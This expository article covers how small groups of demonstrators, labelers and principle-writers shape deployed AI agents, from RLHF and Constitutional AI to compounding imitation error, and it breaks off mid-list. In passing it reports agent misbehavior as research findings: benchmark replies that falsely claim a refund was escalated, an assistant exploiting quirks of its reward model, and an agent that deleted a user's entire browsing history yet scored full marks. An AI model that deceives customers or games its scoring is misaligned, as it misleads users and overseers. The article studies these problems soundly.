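# How few human demonstrators can safely define behavior for many deployed AI agents

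## From a few people's examples to the behavior of many agents

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out a task by taking actions, such as reading a message, looking up a record, calling another program or writing a reply. Most current agents run on a large language model, a system trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. Companies use agents to write software, search documents and serve customers. Learning to predict text does not by itself make a model behave as its developers want, so they train it further with the help of people who show it what to do, judge its output, or write principles for it. This group of people is usually small, but the resulting agents may deal with millions of customers.

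There is no single minimum number of demonstrators needed to keep the agents safe and suited to the people they serve, because demonstrators can be included for quite different reasons and "unsafe" can mean quite different things.

### Three ways to teach an agent about refunds

*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a set of test tasks for business agents, includes a task in which an agent answers support tickets for an online store. The store's rules allow a small goodwill credit, and anything larger needs approval from the finance department. A customer demands a refund far above the limit, and Finance has not approved it. The benchmark includes two tempting wrong replies, one promising the refund and the other falsely claiming that the agent has passed the request to Finance. In a related task, a customer has written on the ticket that someone at the company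 promised a full refund.

The most direct way to teach the agent is by demonstration. An experienced support worker handles the ticket while software records each step. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of how AI models grade agents, lists rules for this kind of refund desk: verify the customer's identity, look up the order, read the refund rules for the item, confirm eligibility before moving any money, refund exactly the authorized amount or escalate, and state in the reply only what the records support. When a worker follows these rules, the software records a sequence of pairs, each consisting of a situation (the ticket plus everything the worker has looked up so far) and the action the worker took in it.

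Behavior cloning is supervised learning on such pairs. For each recorded situation, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the demonstrator's action more probable. Training on many pairs produces a policy, the learned rule that determines the agent's next action from what it observes. The policy gives an output for every ticket, including tickets unlike any the worker handled. The pairs show that the worker escalated a case, but they may not show the reason.

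A second route has people judge replies, which is usually quicker than writing them. A labeler sees the ticket with two candidate replies, say one that explains the limit and offers the credit and one that promises to "see what Finance can do", and marks the better one. That mark is called a preference label. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI combined such labels with demonstrations to make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Labelers wrote example answers, and the researchers trained the main model to imitate them. Labelers then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate model that takes in a prompt and a reply and returns one number, higher for replies that the labelers would probably prefer. In the last step, the main model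 wrote replies to further prompts, the reward model scored them, and training pushed the main model toward high scores, with a penalty for drifting far from the version trained on the labelers' answers. This sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The prompts in the last step had no human labels, so training relied on the reward model's predictions of what labelers would prefer, even where those predictions were wrong.

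Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, reduced the human input much further. They wrote roughly ten principles in plain English and had an AI model apply them. For the store, one principle might be that the agent never misleads a customer about the status of a request. The model drafts a reply, criticizes it using a principle and rewrites it, and is then trained on the rewritten replies. Next, a model uses a principle to pick the better one from each pair of replies, and these picks train a reward model as human labels would. Bai and colleagues still used human labels for helpfulness but none for harmlessness, for which RLHF typically uses tens of thousands. They chose the principles in what they called a "fairly ad hoc" way and thought a larger set of stakeholders should redo them.

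The method has since grown, and a few authors can now shape a very large body of training text. In the January 2026 post *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic replaced a list of standalone principles with a long document that explains its reasons. Anthropic's model, Claude, uses the document to generate conversations in which it is relevant, write replies that fit it, and rank possible replies, all as training material for Claude's successors. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes experiments in which a model trains on AI-written stories and on documents about who Claude is before it trains on a small set of chat transcripts.

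### One policy, many copies

Whichever training method the company uses, the result is a file of numbers that it loads on all its servers. Anthropic's Jason Clinton, quoted on Willison's blog (2024), said that every part of the system loads "the same model file running exactly the same software". The copies' replies still vary because the tickets differ and a model picks its words partly at random, but the policy is the same for every user until the company replaces it.

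A business that deploys the agent normally adapts it with written instructions. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test for conversational agents, includes a realistic set for an airline. If an eligible customer complains about a cancelled flight, the agent may offer a certificate worth $100 per passenger. The amount is $50 per passenger if the flight was delayed and the customer wants to change or cancel the booking. A regular member in basic economy without travel insurance gets nothing, and the agent must not bring up compensation unless the customer asks. Such instructions change the input to the agent's policy without changing the policy itself.

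So the store's manager has a good deal of influence, but it works through habits the agent learned in training. In one Era task, the operator tells the agent never to admit that a refund was denied, and to say instead that the request is with Finance. The benchmark counts obedience as wrong. Whether an agent obeys depends largely on what its policy learned about honesty from people who may never have worked for a store.

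Anthropic's rules make the same distinction. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) let businesses restrict topics and change many defaults, but not have Claude give users false information that could deceive them. They also ask Claude to imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message, because its choices are "more like policies than individual choices", and they warn that its errors can repeat across conversations. For example, a mistake about refund rules in a shared policy can affect customers at every shop that uses the policy, rather than only the customers of one support worker.

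### Competence, representation and coverage

"How few people are enough?" runs together three questions, and they have different answers.

One question is how few examples an agent needs to become competent at the job. Here "safely" means that the agent does no damage through inability. It finds the right order, refunds the right amount and does not invent an approval. The number of examples can be low. In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 78 examples of agent work, and it scored 73.5% on AgencyBench, a test of multi-step tasks. That was 53.7% higher than models trained on 10,000 samples.

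Each of the 78 examples was long, though. They recorded whole jobs, including the model's reasoning, its use of tools and the results, and averaged about 42,400 tokens (word fragments), for a total of about 3.3 million. Sixty of the tasks came from working developers and researchers. The team picked the other 18 from several thousand that an AI model had generated from real code changes, with four doctoral students checking quality. The training also built on a language model that had already learned a great deal. All the examples concerned software and research, and the benchmark result measures skill. It doesn't show whether the agent would turn down an angry customer fairly.

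The question of representation is how few people can stand in for everyone the agent's judgments affect. The store's rules do not settle how far to trust a customer who has lost the receipt, or how blunt a refusal may be, and sensible people differ on both. Here "safely" means that the affected people could accept the agent's judgment calls, and that no group among them regularly comes off worse because nobody like them took part. Ouyang and colleagues kept their team to about 40 contractors because close communication is easier with a small group, and they called it "clearly not representative" of the people who would use the models or be affected by them. They also doubted that any single system could suit everyone's preferences at once. If they are right, a larger group will reveal conflicts of preference but won't resolve them.

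Coverage concerns how few people, producing how many examples, can deal with the rare and dangerous situations. "Safely" here means the agent does nothing seriously harmful in a situation nobody showed it, either because it extends its training correctly or because it stops and asks. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that developers typically test a model on hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. They also found that many queries that look harmless in a test have a small chance of producing the bad behavior on another try.

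Their subject is testing, but the same arithmetic applies to demonstrations. Suppose that one ticket in 100,000 has a combination of features that leads the agent to pay out money it should not. A random set of 1,000 tickets has about a 1% chance of including such a ticket, while a million live tickets will include about ten.

Adding people does not help equally with all three. A thousand labelers working through ordinary tickets would improve representation but might never see a forged promise from staff. One inventive tester, though she represents only herself, could think of that case in an afternoon.

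### What the people are there for

Even where representation is the issue, the size of the group depends on the role its judgments play. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators (its word for labelers). It doesn't specify how many people each role needs, but each suggests a different kind of group.

In the role Coyne calls extension, annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They should answer as the designers would, and the designers may overrule them at any time. If the head of support has a settled view of how generous to be, a handful of well-briefed workers may be enough. More workers would get through more tickets but wouldn't make the result more legitimate. Developers can check the workers' answers against ones the designers wrote, and treat disagreement as noise. Coyne places InstructGPT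 mainly in this role because Ouyang and colleagues said they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. He sees a risk of elitism and paternalism in the role, but thinks it has the merit of keeping responsibility with the developer.

Annotators can instead supply evidence about something the designers do not already know. When that is a fact, such as whether a photograph shows shipping damage, the annotators' competence matters most. Having more annotators also helps. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if each judge is right more often than not and they err independently, a majority is right more often than any one of them. If each judge is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of three is right about 78% of the time, and a majority vote of eleven about 92%. The gain would be much smaller for eleven people trained on the same mistaken memo, because their errors would not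 be independent. Coyne adds that when the question is what might harm people, the group also needs variety, because people in a given position often notice harms that outsiders miss.

The evidence may also be about a community's opinions, such as whether most customers would find a refusal insulting. In that case, the group should normally work like an opinion poll. Agreement among its members no longer indicates quality, and developers should keep the percentages instead of reducing them to the majority view.

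The most demanding role is authority, in which annotators give the developer a reason to act because of who they are, as a legislature does, whether or not their answer is correct. Coyne thinks it implausible that a lone annotator could have such authority. A group might acquire it if its members are a random or representative selection of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by them. He would reserve the role for matters on which reasonable people persistently disagree, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. He leaves tone and style mostly to the company, since it is the company's product. The company would presumably decide much of refund etiquette too.

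### Coyne's objection to mixing the roles

Developers often want several of these things from the same people, and Coyne argues that this mostly fails. Extension and authority cannot be combined, because a company that screens its annotators for agreement with staff, and corrects them when they stray, removes the independence that would have given them authority. Extension and evidence usually clash, because the annotators would be following two standards. They are compatible if the designer's own wish is to follow the facts or the community's view, since the annotators then need only follow those. Evidence and authority can go together, as they do in a jury, which people have reason to respect both for its accuracy and for how it was chosen.

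He describes three ways in which muddled projects go wrong. Some undermine their own purpose, as when a developer asks for community standards and then drops the annotators who disagree with the staff. Others don't tell annotators what their role is. If the instructions are only to make sure that replies are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", one annotator will guess at company policy while another follows her own conscience, and the labels will mix the two. The worst case, in his view, is a developer who advertises independent experts or public representatives but keeps the decisions in-house, so that blame appears to shift to people who never had control.

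Coyne conjectures that unstated roles may partly explain why annotators so often disagree, but there is some evidence against relying heavily on this explanation. Ouyang and colleagues report that researchers in an earlier summarization project agreed with one another about 73% of the time, no more than the hired labelers did on InstructGPT. The tasks differed, but the researchers presumably knew whose standard they were applying. Coyne's argument against screening for agreement and then claiming representativeness seems sound and does not depend on the conjecture.

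Written principles have the same problem. When a company's staff choose the principles, the AI model extends the staff's judgment. When the model decides what "misleading" means in a particular ticket, it draws on the mass of human writing in its training data, which Coyne counts as a kind of evidence, or possibly authority. He also notes a variant in which a representative outside body chooses the principles, so the model extends that body's judgment instead of the company's.

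Coyne's remedy is to use a separate group and procedure for each quality the developer wants. For the store, this might mean a few briefed employees for tone, competent judges for questions of fact, and a broad sample of customers for what counts as insulting. This takes more computing and more organization. It also leaves open how much weight each group's verdict should get when they conflict, for example when the most honest refusal is also the one customers find most insulting. Coyne concedes this, but replies that any training method has to set such weights somehow, and that the question of whether designers, evidence or representatives should decide applies to the weights too.

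## How many people supply the data, and how far a model learns the individuals

Coyne proposes separate groups for separate purposes. The groups developers have documented are mostly small, and a few members usually did most of the work.

Most of the published head counts date from 2022 and 2023. Ouyang and colleagues gave one for InstructGPT. Anthropic gave one for an early assistant trained on people's choices between replies, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), and another for a project that paid people to provoke a chatbot into bad behavior, in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). Google's *LaMDA* (2022) gives figures for an early chatbot, and *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) gives them for a volunteer project. For later models, the best guide is *Decoding Alignment*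 (Chalkidis, 2025), which reviews the public documentation of six model families from five companies, up to GPT-5 and Claude 4.

| Project | People | What they supplied | Share from the busiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (OpenAI, 2022) | about 40 contractors | example answers for 12,725 prompts, rankings for 33,207 | no figure given |
| Helpful-and-harmless assistant (Anthropic, 2022) | about 30 regulars, plus others who worked less often | about 162,000 comparisons | early on, about 20 people gave about 80% |
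| Red teaming (Anthropic, 2022) | 324 crowdworkers | attempts to provoke harmful replies | about 50 people gave about 80% |
| LaMDA (Google, 2022) | 116 in safety labeling | safety ratings | no figure given |
| OpenAssistant (2023) | over 13,500 volunteers | 152,867 messages, 461,292 ratings | a "significant proportion" from a few |
| Llama 2 (Meta, 2023) | undisclosed | about 1.4 million comparisons | undisclosed |
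| GPT-5 (OpenAI) and Claude 4 (Anthropic), 2025 | undisclosed | undisclosed | undisclosed |

A head count can mislead when the work is so uneven. One correction is to square each person's share of the data, add up the squares, and divide 1 by the total. The result is 100 if 100 people contribute equally, but about 4 if one of them supplies half the data and the other 99 split the rest equally. Suppose the 50 busiest people in the red-teaming project each contributed the same amount, and the other 274 each contributed the same smaller amount. The 324 crowdworkers would then be equivalent to about 77 equal contributors, and any unevenness within the two groups would lower that figure.

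*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* includes a second analysis that controls for the most prolific workers, and the main results hardly changed. A developer who is looking for attacks may want to rely on a few inventive people. Concentration among a few workers matters more when the data is meant to express preferences, because the busiest people's tastes then count the most.

How workers are paid can affect who supplies the most data. Anthropic hired roughly half of its regulars through Upwork, where it paid by the hour, and half through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where it paid by the task. The Mechanical Turk workers had a reason to hurry and took on more tasks, supplying 80–85% of the regulars' comparisons in a typical week. OpenAssistant paid nobody but ran daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. Kilcher and colleagues warn that the most engaged volunteers' values and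 interests are probably over-represented. Spanish is also unusually common in their data, which they attribute to publicity from well-known figures in Spanish-speaking machine learning. Of the annotators, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26.

A few people can also supply a large share of the prompts. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, 2% of the users who asked for fiction accounted for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. When the researchers kept only one conversation per user, fiction's share fell from 34% to 7.1%. These people are users, not labelers, and the researchers had to estimate from internet addresses which conversations came from the same person. Still, a developer who drew training prompts from such a log without a limit per person would badly overestimate the public's demand for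 fiction. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used at most 200 prompts from each user account.

After 2023, companies largely stopped reporting how many people supply the data. Chalkidis found no information on how OpenAI hired, selected or prepared labelers for GPT-4 and its successors. Anthropic's later documents mention "several data work platforms" and the kinds of task involved. Meta described how it tested labelers for Llama 2 but not how many it used. The most recent GPT and Claude documents he read don't explain whether or how the companies still use human-collected data. Chalkidis doesn't rule out trade secrecy, but he gives more weight to other causes: the companies now write mainly about reasoning and agents, their methods for human feedback may have changed little, and AI models produce a growing share of the training data.

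The firms that supply the labor publish totals. Mercor, which recruits lawyers, doctors, engineers and other professionals to write and grade training material, said in October 2025 that it had more than 30,000 experts. That figure covers all its clients and projects, so it doesn't show how many people shaped any one model. Mercor could, for example, assign all the insurance questions for a model to six experts.

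### How a small human input grows

InstructGPT contractors ranked four to nine replies to each prompt. Ranking four replies gives 6 pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36. Without ties, the 33,207 ranked prompts would give between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons.

Those pairs are much less informative than the same number of separate judgments, because each batch comes from one person looking at one prompt. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, fitting the training examples at the expense of new ones. They solved the problem by processing all the pairs from one ranking together. To save money, they also had most comparisons judged by only one contractor each, so if that contractor had an odd idea of how to answer a complaint, no one else's judgment could offset it.

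The reward model turns these choices into scores. It gives the preferred reply a score r₁ and the rejected reply a score r₂, and the difference determines how probable the labeler's choice was:

P(labeler prefers reply 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible. The formula doesn't include who made each choice, so forty people's judgments go into one scale. The last step of InstructGPT's training used that scale in place of human judgment on 31,144 prompts.

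To test how far a developer can extend human labels with a reward model, Anthropic's researchers split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained an assistant to score well on the first reward model and used the second only as a check. The two scores rose together up to about 150,000 training samples. Beyond that, the first model's scores rose above the second's, so the assistant was exploiting peculiarities of the first model instead of improving by the standard common to both. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also reports that larger reward models held up better than small ones. Because the same pool of crowdworkers supplied both halves, the experiment can expose quirks in a particular sample of judgments but would miss any quirk that the crowdworkers had in common.

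Written principles, like the ones Bai and colleagues used in place of harmlessness labels, let the same amount of human input produce even more training data. Meta reported in 2024 that models produced most of Llama 3's training data for this stage. Counting labelers therefore misses many of the people who influence the model, since the people who write the principles may never label anything.

Chalkidis found that all six model families share some version of the same three goals: helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The goals come from a 2021 paper led by Anthropic's Amanda Askell. Askell and her colleagues chose them partly because they are "simple and memorable". Chalkidis describes the group as an undeclared authority over the industry. That may be a little strong, since the goals are so broad that each company has had to decide what they mean, but hiring more labelers would not have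 changed the list.

### How few examples can teach a skill

In 2023, a team led by Chunting Zhou fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter language model, LIMA, on 1,000 examples. The researchers wrote 250 of the examples themselves and took the rest from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. Human judges rated LIMA's answers as good as GPT-4's or better 43% of the time. The team proposed that a language model gets nearly all its knowledge from the text it is first trained on, and that the examples mainly show it which style and format to use. Only 13 of the training examples dealt with safety, and LIMA answered 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts safely.

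Two studies from 2025 applied the idea to agents. The first, *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (He, Jin and Liu, 2025), used recordings that two people made in a single day. They recorded themselves doing tasks on Windows computers, at about three minutes a task, and 312 recordings passed the checks. Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet then wrote out the reasoning that might have led to each human action and, for each step, proposed nine other actions that could also have made sense. This produced 27,000 training samples, about a tenth of which contained an action that a person had taken. The resulting agent is called PC Agent-E.

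The original model completed 14.9% of the tasks on a Windows benchmark. Training on the human recordings alone, with the reconstructed reasoning, raised that to 17.2%. Training on the expanded set raised it to 36.0%, above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 32.6%, so most of the gain depended on the AI-written actions. The human recordings still helped, since an agent trained on 3,120 attempts that Claude made alone from start to finish reached only 26.2%. He et al. think this is because the recordings put Claude in a sensible situation at every step, whereas its own attempts could go further and further wrong.

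They also looked at 50 tasks that the new agent completed and the original model had failed. The new agent had improved mainly at planning and at checking its own work. Its knowledge of particular programs and its accuracy with the mouse had not noticeably improved. This pattern fits the LIMA team's explanation. On the 42 office-software tasks, the agent still succeeded only 4.8% of the time.

None of this shows that two people can teach an agent to act safely. He et al. removed impossible tasks from the main benchmark because an agent could score on them by always giving up. That is a fair reason, but it means the benchmark has no task where stopping is correct. A separate Linux test included 30 impossible tasks. The original model correctly declared 86.7% of them impossible, and PC Agent-E only 63.3%. The original model may have given up on nearly everything, since it completed just 4.4%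 of the possible tasks. But the training recordings were of successful work, so they offered little practice in recognizing when to stop.

An agent can also do damage and still score well on a task. In the older version of the benchmark, one task was to clear the YouTube history so that the user could find other pages more easily. An agent that deleted the entire browsing history got full marks. The team corrected that test, but a store could make the same sort of error with its refund agent if it measured only how many tickets the agent closed.

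In the second study, LIMI, four doctoral students supplied the human side of the 78 examples, and OpenAI's GPT-5 acted as the agent. The students kept collecting attempts at each task until one succeeded. The model that Xiao and colleagues trained was therefore largely imitating GPT-5 working under human guidance.

Training on the 78 examples raised GLM-4.5's score on AgencyBench from 45.1% to 73.5%. The same examples raised a smaller version of the model from 17.0% to 34.3%, so the result depended heavily on what the model could already do. Training GLM-4.5 instead on two larger sets of different examples lowered its score, to 29.2% with 260 recordings and to 36.7% with 7,610 examples of web tasks.

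AgencyBench has only ten tasks, all close to the kinds of work in the training set. The average of seven scores from more established tests rose only from 48.7% to 50.0% when the model ran without the special software environment in which the students had collected the examples. On one of those tests, τ²-Bench, the model's score rose from 32.0% to 40.0% on airline tasks but fell from 52.6% to 49.1% on retail tasks, which are the closest to the refund desk. With the special environment, the retail score rose from 36.8% to 45.6%, still below the untrained model's 52.6% without it. The benchmarks cover tool use, programming and scientific computing, but not how the agent responds to a harmful request.

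The amount of work in one example also varies widely. Half of the answers that contractors wrote for InstructGPT were 18 tokens or shorter, about one short sentence. The average LIMI example is more than two thousand times as long as an 18-token answer.

### Testing a model on people it has not learned from

A model trained on a few people's work may partly learn the people rather than the task. Researchers can check for this by testing the model on work from people whose data was kept out of training. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, did this with three datasets of sentences or questions written by crowdworkers. OpenBookQA has multiple-choice science questions, and CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. For MNLI, a worker read a sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it, or did neither.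 Every experiment used BERT, which was strong at the time but is tiny by current standards.

In the first experiment, each example carried a label identifying its writer. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA, and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, although the CommonsenseQA gain was small enough to be chance. The label would not have helped if only the content mattered. It could help if, for example, one writer tends to make the correct answer the longest and another tends to put a negative word in the wrong ones, because a model that knows who wrote a question can use that writer's pattern.

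Next, the researchers removed the labels and trained BERT to predict which of the five busiest writers, if any, had written an example. They scored it by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most of a writer's examples and rarely attributes other people's examples to that writer. BERT identified the MNLI writers poorly but the busiest CommonsenseQA writers very well, so it can evidently infer who wrote an example without a label.

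The most important experiment compared two ways of setting aside test questions. In one, the test questions were a random selection, so their writers also appeared in the training data. In the other, they were all the work of five less active writers, and the training data contained nothing by those five. The researchers repeated this with five different groups of writers for each dataset. The table gives the results, along with the number of equal contributors by the calculation above. (That number is an upper limit, because it treats everyone outside the top five as equally active.)

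| Dataset | Examples | Writers | Share from the top five | Equal contributors, at most | F1 for recognizing the busiest writers | Change in accuracy on unseen groups, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 53% | 12 | 0.8 for the top writer | −23.3 to −12.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 70% | 10 | 0.76 to 0.91 | −9.5 to +6.5 |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 22% | 67 | below 0.5 | −4.6 to +2.5 |

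The evidence is clear for OpenBookQA, where accuracy fell for all five groups. The largest drop was 23 points, but its exact size is uncertain because that test had only about 44 questions. The CommonsenseQA results are too noisy to show much in either direction.

A model might do worse on some writers' questions only because those questions are harder. Geva and colleagues tested this with the five writers who contributed the most examples to each dataset. They held out all of one writer's examples, then moved 10%, 20% or 30% of them into the training data, removing other examples to keep the total the same. If the writer's questions were only harder, training on a few of them should not help much. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the writer's remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points for all five writers. On MNLI, accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that MNLI writers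 differed mostly in how hard their examples were.

Geva and colleagues point to MNLI's size and its more even spread of work to explain why it did so much better. Counted as equal contributors, CommonsenseQA's 132 writers amounted to no more people than OpenBookQA's 84, which supports the second explanation. But MNLI also has far more examples, and three datasets are too few to separate the two causes. The sizes of these effects may not hold for today's models, which have learned far more before fine-tuning. The testing method still applies, and Geva and colleagues recommend that different people write the test and training data.

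OpenAI ran a similar test on InstructGPT and found a much smaller drop. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on the judgments of four groups, and tested them on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been held out once. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers in their training groups and 69.6% of those made by held-out labelers. Guessing would get 50%, so the models lost about an eighth of their advantage over guessing. Two labelers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, so the reward models predicted a held-out labeler's choice almost as well as another labeler's choice would have.

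The people in the test group, however, belonged to the same team of about 40 as those in the training groups. To join, each had taken a screening test that measured, among other things, how closely they agreed with OpenAI's researchers about which texts were sensitive and which replies were better, with a rough cutoff of 75% agreement. Afterwards they all worked from the same instructions and asked their hard questions in the same chat room. If the whole team had shared a blind spot, it would have appeared in both the training groups and the test group, and the score would still have looked fine.

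In a second check, OpenAI hired another set of labelers who had not taken the screening test and who produced no training data. They preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, about as often as the original team did. This is good evidence that the original team's preferences were not unusual. But GPT-3 often ignored instructions, so people could easily agree on the better model while disagreeing about how blunt a refusal should be. The new labelers also came from the same two vendors, Upwork and Scale AI, so both groups may share fluent English, a willingness to take this sort of job, and a sense of what clients want from it. The result suggests that other labelers from those vendors would have similar preferences, but it is weak evidence about customers who would never sign up with either vendor.

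Anthropic's experience suggests that recruitment can matter a lot. It chose its crowdworkers for the quality of their conversations and did not filter them by agreement, and its researchers agreed with them only about 63% of the time. The conversations were open-ended and perhaps harder to judge, so selection probably does not explain the whole gap.

Another reason the drop was so much smaller for InstructGPT than for OpenBookQA is that the OpenBookQA workers wrote the questions, and writing is full of personal habits. InstructGPT's labelers, in this test, only chose between texts that models had written, so their choices could reveal their taste but not their phrasing. The same contractors also wrote demonstrations, where their phrasing did go into the model, but the 69.6% figure doesn't measure that effect. A store that trains its refund agent on recordings from three support workers is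 closer to the OpenBookQA case, and would benefit from testing the agent on tickets that a fourth worker handled.

### When demonstrators differ in what they do

Robotics researchers have studied differences between demonstrators more directly, because a robot's action is a physical movement that they can measure. In the standard example, two drivers teach a car to get past an obstacle in the middle of a wide road. One always steers a meter to the left and the other a meter to the right, and both routes are safe.

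Suppose the car must predict a single steering position, a, and training penalizes its squared error. If left is −1, right is +1, and each driver supplies the same number of examples, the average penalty is ½(a + 1)² + ½(a − 1)², or a² + 1. This is smallest when a is 0, so the best prediction by this measure is to drive straight into the obstacle. More examples from the same two drivers would only reinforce that prediction.

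The averaging problem comes from having the model predict a single number. A policy that assigns a probability to each possible action can learn that left and right are both common and straight ahead is not. Language models choose each token from a set of probabilities, so an agent that learned from a generous support worker and a strict one need not produce a compromise that neither would accept. It may instead grant the credit to one customer and refuse it to the next by chance. It could also start a reply in one worker's manner and finish it in the other's, although the words it has already written usually help keep it consistent.

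The best-known comparison of robot demonstrators is robomimic, which Ajay Mandlekar and colleagues published in 2021. For several simulated tasks, they collected 200 demonstrations from one skilled operator and 300 from six operators of mixed ability, two rated worse, two okay and two better. One task was to pick up a square nut and fit it onto a peg. Plain behavior cloning succeeded at this about 79% of the time when trained on the expert's demonstrations, but only about 53% when trained on the mixed group's larger set. A policy with a memory of its recent observations narrowed the gap, succeeding 84% of the time with the expert's data and 78% with the group's. Memory may help because recent observations indicate whose way of doing the task the robot is following.

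One good demonstrator can therefore be better than six uneven ones for teaching competence. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of demonstrators, because the six differed from the expert in skill as well as style. Six equally skilled operators might have done less harm, or none. The comparison also doesn't test representation, because everyone agrees on where the nut should go.

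For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Fanqi Lin and colleagues collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 trials with real robots to study what a robot needs in order to work in places it has never seen. Success in new surroundings rose roughly as a power law with the number of different environments and objects in the training data. Extra demonstrations in the same environment with the same object soon stopped helping. Guided by these results, four people collected enough data for two tasks in one afternoon, and the robots succeeded about 90% of the time in new places with new objects.

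In a 2025 study, the company Physical Intelligence trained its household robot model, π0.5, on data from increasing numbers of homes. With data from about 100 homes, the robot performed about as well in homes it had not seen as a version trained on data from those homes.

For a support desk, the equivalent would be to have the same few workers handle many kinds of store, product and complaint before hiring more workers to handle the usual cases. That is a reasonable guess, but the robot studies varied the rooms and objects and did not set out to vary the people. Four careful collectors were enough to teach a robot to cope with a new kitchen, but these experiments could not have shown whether four would be enough for a task in which careful people disagree about the right action.

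## Why small imitation errors grow over a long task

Collecting data in many kitchens, or from many kinds of store, prepares an agent for different surroundings, but an agent also creates new situations through its own actions. If it opens the wrong customer's order at the third step of a refund, the eligibility check, the amount and the reply will all be based on that order. The support workers who made the recordings seldom opened a wrong order, so the agent has had little chance to learn how to notice the mistake and go back.

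A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in the training data and those an agent meets in use. Here the agent's own mistake causes the shift, and the unfamiliar situation makes another mistake more likely. Researchers call the resulting growth in total error "compounding error." *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, concludes that a policy can imitate its demonstrations very accurately and still fail at the task, because success depends on whether those demonstrations cover the situations that come up when the policy is in control.

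### How errors can grow with the square of a task's length

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the total loss from these errors can grow with the square of the horizon T, the number of steps in the task. Suppose that a wrong step adds 1 to the loss and a right step adds 0, and that ε is the chance that the policy chooses a different action from the demonstrator's, averaged over the situations the demonstrator meets.

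Until its first mistake, the agent has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done. It is therefore still in familiar situations, where its chance of a mistake at each step is about ε. After the mistake, nothing in the training limits the damage, so the bound assumes the worst, which is that every remaining step is wrong. A first mistake at step t then spoils T − t + 1 steps, including its own. Adding up over all the steps at which the first mistake could happen gives

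expected cost ≤ ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = ε × T(T + 1)/2

The bound is usually written as T²ε, which is simpler but looser. This form also holds when mistakes are more likely at some steps than at others, because the chances of a mistake at each step add up to Tε and the first mistake can spoil at most T steps.

The table applies this to a policy that errs once in a thousand steps (ε = 0.001), assuming each step carries the same independent risk.

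| Steps in the task | Wrong steps if the agent corrects each mistake at once | Wrong steps if the first mistake spoils every later step | The bound, T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

The agent is equally accurate in both middle columns. It gets through 100 steps without a mistake about 90% of the time, and through 1,000 steps about 37% of the time. The columns differ only in what happens after a mistake, but that difference raises the number of wrong steps in the longest task from 1 to 368.

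A game adapted from Vodrahalli's lecture notes, *Imitation Learning* (2017), shows how one slip can cause many later errors. In each round, the player sees a picture of a 0 or a 1 and presses a button marked 0 or 1. In the first round, the correct button matches the picture. After that, a 0 means the correct button is the same as in the previous round, and a 1 means it has switched. The player gets no feedback, so it has to assume its last press was correct. After one slip, a player that otherwise follows the rule is wrong in every round until it slips again. The expert never slips, so recordings of the expert contain no examples of recovering from a slip. With a slip rate of 0.001 per round, the player gets an average of about 4.7 rounds wrong in a 100-round game and 284 in a 1,000-round game.

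Errors compound less in most tasks. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), which introduced the best-known remedy, includes a test on handwritten words. The program identified each letter from its image and its own guess at the previous letter. When trained only with correct previous letters, it got 83.6% of letters right, and training on its own guesses raised this to 85.5%. The gain was small because a wrong guess affected only a small part of the next input, and the program could still use the next letter's image to identify it correctly.

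### DAgger and its cost in the demonstrator's time

The remedy is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It uses on-policy data, meaning training data from situations that the model's own actions produced. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with an empty dataset and any initial policy.
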